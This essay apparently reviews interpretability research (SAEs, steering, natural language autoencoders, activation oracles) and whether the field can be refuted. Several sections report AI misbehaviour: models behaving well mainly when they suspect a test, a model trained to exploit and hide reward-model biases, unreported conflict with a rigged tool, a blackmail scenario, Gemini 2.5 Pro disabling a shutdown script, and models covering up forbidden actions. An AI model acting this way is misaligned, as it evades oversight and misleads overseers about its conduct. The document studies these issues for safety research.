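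All 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Misaligned actions rose from 0% to at most 8 to 9%, though most directions produced 1 to 5% or none. Ten randomly chosen SAE latents, applied at the same strength, produced no misaligned actions, so it is unlikely that any large disturbance would have had the same effect. The size of the effect is uncertain because, with 100 scenarios, an observed rate of 8% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 4 to 15%, and the highest of 14 results is probably partly due to luck.

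According to Google DeepMind's post, the best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better than this simple method. In 2024 the team would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept. The comparison was not tightly controlled, since Anthropic scaled the SAE directions to a common length but not the directions from prompts. In a further experiment with longer automated audits, one of the two directions with the broadest effects came from an SAE and the other from prompts. SAEs also helped earlier in the investigation, when researchers found latents that had become more active on misalignment tests over the course of training. This fits the pattern in which researchers use SAEs to find what to look for and simpler methods for the rest of the work.

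The 8% figure may not be the model's true rate of misalignment. The directions might have contained something related to ethics as well as to testing, in which case subtracting them could have caused the misbehaviour directly. If so, steering should also have caused misbehaviour where the model seldom suspected a test. In a set of scenarios about financial crime, the model mentioned testing in only 10% of its answers, and steering left misaligned actions at zero, which is mild evidence against this explanation. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, where the model always mentioned testing, steering raised misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that awareness of testing explained part of the model's good behaviour and that the model had also really improved.

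This is the clearest case of work on a model's internals repairing a safety test for a commercial model. But Google DeepMind classes it as a use of internals rather than interpretability, because the researchers controlled the model without understanding how it recognised a test. The result supports the claim that some directions in activations matter for safety, but it doesn't depend on anyone being able to explain the rest of the network.

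### How a natural language autoencoder works

Both a probe and a steering direction require someone to choose the concept beforehand. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) requires no such choice, and its output is a few short paragraphs that anyone can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method in May 2026 and applied it to several of Anthropic's Claude models. It works as follows:

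1. The researchers run the model they want to study, the target, on some text and save one activation, x, from a middle or late layer.
2. A copy of the target, called the verbalizer, gets a prompt asking it to describe an activation, with x inserted where the vector for a word would normally go. It writes a description of under 500 tokens.
3. Another copy, called the reconstructor, gets only the description. It has to produce a list of numbers, x̂, as close to x as possible.
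4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error ‖x − x̂‖².

This is the same reconstruction error that an SAE minimises, except that a piece of text replaces the sparse list of latents. The reconstructor can learn from this error by gradient descent, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a series of discrete words. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that gave better reconstructions.

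A description can give a low reconstruction error without being readable or true. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. After this step alone, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to between 60 and 80%. In early runs without this step, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text even though the reconstructions were improving.

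An NLA doesn't assume that features are directions or that few of them are active at once, so it could succeed even if those assumptions caused SAEs to fail. But its training has the same weakness as an SAE's. In the experiments on artificial data, SAEs gave respectable reconstructions from the wrong features, and an NLA could in principle give good ones from false descriptions or a private code. The team tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their points. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

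### Tests with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs in five settings where they could predict what an activation should contain, such as traits of a user that a reader could infer from the conversation. Scores improved during training on all five tests for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. They point out that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all of these tests, so the results show that NLAs improve with training but don't show that they are necessary.

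Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did much better than Qwen by reading the text alone. A stronger reader may therefore be a good substitute for an NLA when the model being studied is small, but nobody has a stronger reader for the most capable models, which worry people most.

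The descriptions also have some causal connection to behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

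A harder experiment used a prompt that rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the team edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized, the model gave odd answers more often. The edit contained no odd number for the model to copy, so this result gives better evidence than the rhyme experiment did that the description had captured something the model was using. But the model's behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

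### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the answer was in Russian, and the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user had mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian answer. The same pattern appeared in four more transcripts with four other languages.

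The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which confirmed the guess independently of the NLA. This is a strong case of discovery because the NLA's output suggested an explanation that few people would have thought to test.

In another case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool for running code. The tool was rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers checked this with an older method, attribution graphs, which estimate how SAE latents affect an output. They found latents for "ends with 91" active on the original problem.

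Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public summary, reports that on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, there were signs that the model thought it was being tested. The same signs appeared in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never mentioned a test, and in under 1% of real conversations. For each transcript, the team picked 50 tokens at random from the model's responses and had a language model judge whether any of the 50 descriptions suggested that the model thought it was being tested.

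A transcript counts as aware if any of its 50 descriptions qualifies, so false alarms are a serious risk. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would count as aware. The low figure for real conversations shows that false alarms are rare on ordinary text. They could still be more common on benchmarks, because the verbalizer is a capable language model and might recognise a benchmark question from its topic. One description that counted as aware only noted that the task fitted the format of SWE-bench.

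The team could not check the descriptions against the model's actual beliefs, so it tried changing those beliefs. Steering towards awareness of testing raised the measured rate of suspicion on all six tests where the team tried it, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. These results support using the measure to compare two tests or two versions of a model, but they don't show that the model suspected a test on exactly 26% of the programming problems.

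### Finding a hidden objective

The best evidence that NLAs find things other methods miss comes from an auditing game. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional research paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was exploiting them. For instance, the model put chocolate in recipes because the paper listed a preference for chocolate. An automated auditor, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the common cause of this odd behaviour.

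When auditors had no access to the model's training data, they succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even if they had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the game. They revealed latents for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a reward model's bias.

The comparison was not quite even. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both tools on general text, without the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of those documents. The verbalizer might have drawn on that knowledge instead of reading the activation. One result suggests that this knowledge doesn't fully explain the NLA's output: NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models in general, even though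 they too would have started with knowledge of the documents. If a correct clue did come from the weights, it would be about as useful to an auditor, but it would be much weaker evidence that NLAs read activations more accurately than SAEs.

Even the successful auditors succeeded only about one time in seven. When auditors could search the pretraining data, which included the invented documents, simple searches did well and the NLA added nothing.

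### Invented content

NLA descriptions often contain falsehoods. One description for the couplet about the carrot quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket" that wasn't in the prompt. Readers can catch errors like this by looking at the prompt, but they can't use it to check a claim that the model is planning to deceive someone.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to extract the checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the original text. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about details. A description of a text on Korean royal history, for example, might correctly identify the subject but name a chronicle the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The overall rate of false claims was substantial and changed little during training.

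They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. They recommend reading descriptions for repeated themes and confirming anything important by another method.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more and more unsupported details. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, scores on all tests improved over the first 100 rounds of training. By round 500, the descriptions had become less informative about how Qwen solved mathematics problems, although the reconstructions were still improving. Rewarding true claims during a short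 final phase made descriptions more accurate, but when the researchers used that reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague.

One explanation, from Denamganaï's *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is that training rewards a description for pointing to the right activation, but never for ruling out a false account of it. Denamganaï used the reconstructor from a released NLA to test which description better matched an activation. The right description beat descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat a version of itself with one claim changed, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

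With only 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is compatible with chance. The experiment also depends on the original description being true. Since many claims in descriptions are false, some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would push the score towards 50% even for a good judge. The argument about training doesn't depend on these numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes much the same point, that a sentence can identify an internal state without describing what the state does.

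NLAs have also done poorly at predicting what a model would have done in other circumstances, which an explanation of why it did something should help with. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

### Activation oracles

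An activation oracle is also a copy of the target model that takes activations as input, but it answers specific questions about them, such as whether they represent the current situation as a test. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for four models on about a million examples. Training the one for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on a single high-end processor, while the main training phase of an NLA for the larger Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on sixteen such processors.

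Oracles need training questions with known answers, and the answers they give depend on how a question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording could change their own oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. A question also gives an oracle hints it can use to make up a plausible answer. If researchers had asked whether Claude represented the user as Russian, an oracle could have guessed yes, so an NLA that mentions Russian without being given a question is better evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one precaution, which is to ask whether the model is "in evaluation or in deployment" with the options in both orders and average the results.

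*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle might also reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and answer from that text. A correct answer then reveals nothing beyond what a reader would get from the transcript. An oracle's failure is just as hard to interpret, because an activation can contain a concept that the oracle can't put into words. For that reason, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) treats the presence of a concept and the oracle's ability to describe it as separate properties.

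### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of single words instead of prose. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, introduced it as a way to find concepts that a model is ready to talk about, whether or not it does so. For each layer, the researchers measure how small changes in an activation would change the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. To read an activation x, they compute

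lens(x) = softmax(W_U norm(J x))

Here "norm" rescales the vector, W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging picks out which tokens an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, not only those it leads to in one context.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the lens sometimes produced words such as "fake" and "fictional" while a model was taking a safety test, and that suppressing the corresponding directions could bring out harmful behaviour. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the lens produced "reward" and "bias". These findings agree with the results of steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 and of the auditing game. The method also leaves far less room for invention, because a fixed matrix can produce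 misleading words but not a made-up account.

Like SAEs, the lens relies on the assumption that concepts are directions. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Its output is also mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. A later version, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe in *Circuits Updates* for October 2026, groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. It more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. In a collection of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Nanda reports an independent replication of some of the original findings on an open model.

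### Which aims these successes support

These tools strengthen the case for discovery most. Tracing the Russian answers to faulty training data was a real and unexpected finding, and the auditing game compared auditors with and without the tool, a comparison that most of the evidence for SAEs lacked. Suppose someone's confidence in discovery had fallen from 0.6 to 0.56 after the failure of SAEs. If they think such successes had a 0.6 chance of occurring if the program is sound for this aim and a 0.2 chance if it isn't, their confidence should now be about 0.79. The success of linear probes shouldn't raise it much further, because probes already worked before SAEs existed and people had presumably taken that into account.

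None of this makes complete explanation much more likely, so the failure of SAEs still lowers confidence in achieving it. A working probe shows that people can read some facts from a model's activations, and steering shows that some directions affect what the model does, but both would be possible in a network that nobody could ever fully explain. An NLA describes what an activation contains at one point, not how the model computed it. The verbalizer is also as large and as poorly understood as the model it describes.

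For verification, the tools have so far been more useful for casting doubt on good results than for confirming them. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that Anthropic couldn't take a misalignment rate of 0% at face value. If the rate had stayed at zero, that would have been only some reassurance, because the steering might have failed to remove the model's awareness of being tested. NLAs are also too slow to cover everything a model does, since describing each activation takes hundreds of tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

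In one reported test, where Claude Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model stated its suspicion that it was being tested in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. This was partly because the 50 randomly chosen tokens seldom included the relevant passage. But even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the written statement gave no sign that the model suspected a test. An NLA's failure to mention deception is therefore weak evidence that there isn't any.

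## Whether a portfolio of methods can be refuted

By the end of 2026, researchers who had lost faith in SAEs could turn to parameter decomposition, to the neurons themselves, or to language models that describe activations in prose. If all of these disappoint, someone will propose another method. Sceptics therefore worry that no result could convince the field that the program itself had failed.

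The claim that SAEs can explain a language model completely is about one method, so bad results for that method count against it. The claim that some method can do this is harder to refute. It is compatible with the failure of every method tried so far, since a later one may work, and it usually has no deadline. If people can also change the aim, for instance from explaining a model to monitoring it, they can avoid refutation without finding a better method.

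### Popper and Lakatos

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Einstein's theory of gravity qualified because it predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and astronomers might have measured a different angle. Popper recognized that a bare claim that something exists does not qualify. One of his later examples was the claim that some sequence of Latin verses, recited in the right way, makes the Devil appear. Nobody can refute this by reciting verses, since there are always more to try. In the same way, nobody can refute the claim that some interpretability method will work by showing that particular methods fail.

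One success would prove the claim that some interpretability method can work. The claim can also be refuted if it is limited to a particular network and a deadline. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center released tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, that perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They tried hard to understand one with 432 but did not succeed. The claim that some method will fully explain the 432-parameter network by the end of 2028 could turn out to be false, which would be bad news for anyone hoping to explain a model with billions of parameters.

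Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's in London, thought that a strict reading of Popper's demand would have eliminated most good theories early on. In his 1970 essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he proposed judging a series of theories together instead of judging each theory alone. A research program has a core that its members agree not to give up, surrounded by assumptions that they change when predictions fail. Lakatos considered this legitimate as long as the changes predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and he called such a program progressive. If the changes only explain failures after they have happened, the program is degenerating.

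A change to a theory is progressive only if it makes a new prediction that could turn out to be wrong, and some of what it predicts is then confirmed. Astronomers made a progressive change when they saved Newton's theory by proposing Neptune, because they predicted where the planet would be and observers found it there. Proposing Vulcan was not progressive, because it also made a new prediction but nobody found the planet.

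Lakatos set no deadline for a degenerating program to recover. He was impressed by the case of William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute this for a century, until chemists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37. Lakatos concluded that people may reasonably stay with a degenerating program, provided they do not deny its poor record. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit can never require anyone to abandon a program. The objection seems right, but the standard can still show which changes to a program deserve credit.

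### What each change of method predicted

The core claim of interpretability research is that a model's internals have a structure people can find and understand. Superposition, features as directions and the use of SAEs belong to the surrounding assumptions. Researchers have changed these assumptions in several ways since 2025, and the changes carry different risks.

The return to neurons was the riskiest change. By Cammarata's account, the field began by studying neurons and circuits directly, and fell back on learned dictionaries only because networks looked tangled. Cammarata predicted that small networks would have general neurons where superposition implies mixed ones, and his experiments on image models matched this prediction. He also had to give up a belief that he and much of the field had defended, which people rarely do when they are making excuses.

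As testingthewaters notes, nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether his results apply to the architectures those companies keep secret, so they may not extend to the models that matter most. The return to neurons also makes it harder to treat a failure as final, because the field had already given up on reading neurons once. But Cammarata blames that earlier failure specifically on the old architecture and weak tools, and he has some experimental evidence for this.

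Parameter decomposition also led to new predictions. If SAEs split features because they don't account for how the model uses its activations, a method based on the model's computation should not keep splitting them as its capacity grows. This held on a four-layer language model, but the method performed poorly in an outside test on larger models. By Lakatos's standard, the switch to parameter decomposition is progressive on small models, but this hasn't been confirmed on large ones.

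In the auditing game, auditors with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) sometimes found the hidden objective without seeing the model's training data. Earlier work on the task had not done this, according to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. The result is new for discovery, but it does not support the hope of complete explanation, because an NLA might work just as well on a network with no separable parts.

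Returning to linear probes produced no new predictions about networks, because probes already worked before SAEs existed. Using them is sensible, but it cannot count as progress for the program. Peng and colleagues' proposal that SAEs are for unknown concepts partly explained existing results, and they softened it when favourable results appeared on known concepts. Of these changes, their proposal is the only clear case of a retreat that Lakatos would have counted against the program.

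### How much repeated failures should count

The earlier calculation for SAEs extends to the failure of several methods. Suppose again that someone gives the program a 0.6 probability of being sound, or odds of 1.5. Each method has a 0.4 chance of succeeding if the program is sound and a 0.05 chance of seeming to succeed if it is unsound. If the methods fail independently, each failure multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. After three failures the odds are 1.5 × 0.63³, or about 0.38, which is a probability of 0.27. After five, the probability is 0.13.

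The table gives the probability that the program is sound after different numbers of independent failures, always starting from 0.6.

| Chance that each method succeeds if the program is sound | 1 failure | 3 failures | 5 failures | 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Repeated failures can come close to refuting a portfolio, but only if people thought each method had a real chance of working. Someone in the top row of the table has less than 0.1 confidence that the program is sound after six failures. Someone in the bottom row needs 49 failures to get there, and if a method's chance of success were 0.05 whether or not the program was sound, no number of failures would matter. A defender who decides after each failure that the method was always a long shot is moving down the table,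 where each failure counts for less. To prevent this, researchers could record their estimate of a method's chances before they see the results.

The bottom row raises another difficulty for defenders. If five methods each had only a 0.1 chance of success, there was a 59% chance that all five would fail even in a sound program. Most of the remaining hope then rests on methods that nobody has tried, perhaps because nobody has thought of them. This position is coherent, but it gives little reason to expect much from any current project.

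The probability also depends on whether the failures are independent. If all five methods fail because they rest on the same false assumption, they count as one failure, and the probability is 0.49 instead of 0.13. This helps the defender only if other methods don't need that assumption. For instance, hardly any plan for complete explanation could work without separable parts.

The figure of 0.05 for false successes may be too low. Méloux and colleagues list several kinds of method that have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, including probes, SAEs and even analyses that intervene on the network. If the chance of a false success were 0.3, one success would raise the probability from 0.6 to only 0.67, compared with 0.92 when the chance is 0.05. Five failures would lower it from 0.6 to 0.41, compared with 0.13. Weak tests make both successes and failures less informative,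 which helps a research program continue whatever the results.

A large portfolio makes false successes even more likely. The brain scan of the dead salmon seemed to show activity because the standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some part of the brain was bound to look active by chance. If five methods each have a 5% chance of a false success, there is a 23% chance that at least one will seem to work. With twenty methods, the chance is 64%. A field that drops its failures and judges itself by whichever method currently looks best will therefore tend to be too optimistic, even if everyone in it is honest.

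### The case for expecting failure

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make the broadest case against the program in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Their target is the attempt to explain a model from its neurons and circuits upwards. They cite a record of disappointments going back to 2015:

- Researchers made images that strongly activated single neurons in image models. Many neurons responded to unrelated things, and typical images were abstract and hard to name.
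- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but the pattern vanished on a different collection of text.
- A team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of its Chinchilla model that handled one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
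- SAEs lost to a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

These five disappointments amount to about three failures of complete explanation, counting Chinchilla, where the work partly succeeded. The image-model neurons and the BERT neuron count as one failure because both were disappointments for the same approach, labelling neurons by whatever activates them most. Saliency maps don't count because they were never meant to explain how a network computes its answer. If each method had a 0.4 chance of success, three independent failures should lower belief in the program to 0.27, whereas five would lower it to 0.13. If each had a 0.2 chance, three failures would lower it to 0.47. And if Cammarata is right, better tools have reversed one of the three. The record justifies serious doubt, though less than five independent failures would.

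The other arguments do not depend on interpretability's track record. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare language models to the weather and to the mind, whose behaviour depends on countless weak interactions. Meteorologists don't follow single molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. A leading model's weights also fill terabytes, but a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could replace the weights, nobody would have needed such a large model. A shorter explanation has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

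This is a good argument against expecting one person to understand a whole model. It is weaker against a long explanation that people consult in parts, as engineers do with an operating system's source code. It hardly affects discovery, because a finding can be short enough to state in one sentence, such as that Claude answered in Russian because of badly translated training examples. It applies strongly to verification, because someone who wants to show that a model will never deceive its users cannot leave out the unusual cases.

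Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that developers should spend less on mechanistic interpretability and plan on the assumption that it will fail. They still favour representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons, much as probes and steering do. They report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. So they reject complete explanation but not the whole interpretability program in the sense used here, since they expect useful control of models by other means.

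The two published versions of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay also show how easily blame spreads from one method to a whole field. In the website version, they write that Google DeepMind was giving lower priority to SAEs, which is what the team had announced. In the newsletter version, they write that the company was giving lower priority to its mechanistic interpretability work. This was an overstatement in March 2025, though it had become much closer to the truth by the end of that year.

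Christopher Potts, the Stanford researcher who called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, still defends the field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) recommends judging interpretability claim by claim and is wary of dismissing whole areas. Potts has seen several dismissed areas come to dominate AI, including neural networks and, in 2022, reinforcement learning. These examples show that an area's popularity is a poor guide to its prospects, but they include only areas that succeeded. A fair estimate of how often dismissed areas recover would also need to count those that never did.

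Potts replies to the argument from complexity that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Researchers can record every number in a network and change any of them, which no biologist can do with a brain. But complete access to a system does not make a short explanation of it possible. The underlying disagreement between Potts and Hendrycks is about whether the important behaviour of a network can be described briefly, and Potts's view that it can rests more on optimism than on evidence.

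Potts gives more evidence of practical value. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a model that continue patterns seen earlier in the text, led to better designs for another family of language models. Studying how models represent word positions helped make very long inputs possible. Potts concedes that interpretability had no safety success story as of August 2025. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, its developers noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, with no known help from circuits or activations. Later that year, steering exposed the misleading result in the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is at least a partial success story of the kind Potts lacked.

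### Google DeepMind's change of aim

Changing a field's aim protects it from refutation better than changing its method, because every old failure becomes irrelevant. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that over the past year their team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable task that can stand in for it, and use whichever method works, starting with the simplest.

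The team concedes that, strictly speaking, it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering. It cannot rule out that this would work with more time and money, and wants it to remain one bet among many. But complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, the team expected powerful AI fairly soon, and it thought it could reduce the risks without a complete explanation. It therefore dropped complete explanation as its own aim because the likely benefit did not justify the effort.

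The team's account of what went wrong supports the sceptics on one point. For much of 2024, the team measured SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given level of sparsity. In hindsight, they had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make activations readable. Newer designs reduced the error, but nobody knew how small it needed to be. A research program is hard to refute when its members can't say what a better score means. Partly for that reason, the team now asks of each proxy task whether success would change anyone's mind about the larger goal.

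This approach has made single projects easier to refute. The team recommends limiting open exploration to a fixed period, often two weeks, and then trying to show that the findings let someone do or predict something. Researchers who cannot show this may extend the period once and should then usually stop.

The program as a whole has become harder to refute because the team has broadened its subject. The team used to study models' internals in order to understand them. It now includes any work that either uses internals or aims at understanding. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, counts simply because it uses the model's internals.

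Another of the team's examples did not use the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would soon shut down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was merely confused, because it could not both finish its problems and shut down. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

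That was good research, and it answered an important question about the model. But it was a success for black-box methods, and it isn't evidence about whether people can understand a network's internals. If successes like this counted towards the original program, the program could never fail as long as reading a model's output was sometimes useful. The team says that its new approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability and that it doesn't care much what the approach is called. But anyone assessing the original program has to count its successes separately from those of black-box methods.

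### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim was once to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Its priorities have "shifted substantially" over the past year. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes what models do at other levels of detail.

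Most of Lindsey's reasons concern the need for interpretability now. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". Models' written reasoning may also be becoming a less reliable guide to their thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. These would be good reasons to change priorities even if the work on complete explanation had been going well.

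Lindsey acknowledges that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Anthropic is closer to having postponed that goal than to having abandoned it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still starts from the hope of reading a network as one reads a computer program.

Turner and colleagues studied an obstacle that would remain even if researchers had a perfect list of features. Features in different layers affect each other through a space with relatively few dimensions, so the connections between them overlap. Two features that never occur together can have a strong connection that does nothing useful, and someone reading the weights might mistake it for part of a mechanism. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model to find such connections and measure whether they help or harm its predictions. If researchers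 could identify these connections reliably, they might be able to remove them and see the circuits the model had learned. This work pursues the old aim, but in a model far smaller than commercial ones.

Both teams have been open about changing their aims, as Lakatos required of people who stay with a struggling program. Others should still account for these changes when they add up the evidence. In the earlier estimates, confidence in complete explanation fell from 0.6 to between 0.32 and 0.49 after SAEs failed, while confidence in discovery rose to about 0.79 after newer tools succeeded. Someone who quoted 0.79 as the figure for "interpretability" would present a loss as a gain by changing which aim the word refers to.

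### Understanding and measurable results

Some critics of the pragmatic approach want more understanding, and others think its standard of success is too loose. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the researcher yogesh imagines two scoreboards. One records whether researchers learned something real about how a model works, and the other records whether a chosen measure of safety improved. Working with internals is slow and expensive. If funding depends on beating black-box methods on the second scoreboard, only research that improved the measure will survive, and researchers will gradually stop using the first scoreboard.

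NLAs are the main example. They do not explain a mechanism, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of a description. They may also fail as monitors, because they sometimes invent content. yogesh thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the measure.

The criticism of NLAs as explanations is fair, but their record at discovery is better than yogesh allows. The broader criticism also fails to account for ways to test understanding itself. Nanda and colleagues allow the stand-in task to be simply a falsifiable prediction from a hypothesis about the model. In the auditing game, for example, players win by finding out what a model is really trying to do. Under this standard, which is close to Lakatos's, a theory of how a network works can earn credit by predicting facts that nobody expected, even if no measure of safety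 improves.

The pragmatic approach has a more serious gap. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, broadly supports the approach but finds no procedure in it for noticing when a measure stops being a good substitute for the real goal. Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to look for weaknesses in their own tasks but don't specify who should do this or when. They also say that the real goal, which concerns future models unlike today's, can rarely be studied directly. Researchers can already test, and possibly refute, the claim that a probe detects a certain kind of misuse, but they can't decisively test the claim that a run of such successes prepares people for much more capable models until those models exist, when a failure might be harmful.

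Others fear that the demand for measurable results will prevent breakthroughs. Amer discusses a commenter who argued that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their work would change the world. A rule that favours research with a clear path to practical benefit might have excluded both. Nanda and colleagues reply that this may well be true, and they disagree among themselves about how much open-ended research the field needs. They think researchers tend to do such work anyway because they enjoy it, so an additional researcher would usually do more good by being pragmatic.

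The comparison with Newton and Darwin supports open-ended interpretability less than it first appears to. Neither man could have predicted the practical uses of his theory, but both theories included many claims that observations could have contradicted. Researchers can defend curiosity-driven work that has no planned use, but it is harder to defend ten years of such work without a surprising and correct prediction.

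### Many methods as insurance

Defenders can also reply that a portfolio was never meant to be a scientific hypothesis. People spread their money over several investments because they do not know which will do well, and nobody calls this an attempt to avoid refutation. If the program is sound and each of five methods then has an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 67%. If the chance that the program is sound is 60%, the overall chance of success is about 40%. A developer worried about deceptive AI might reasonably fund the program at those odds, and might keep funding it at much lower ones.

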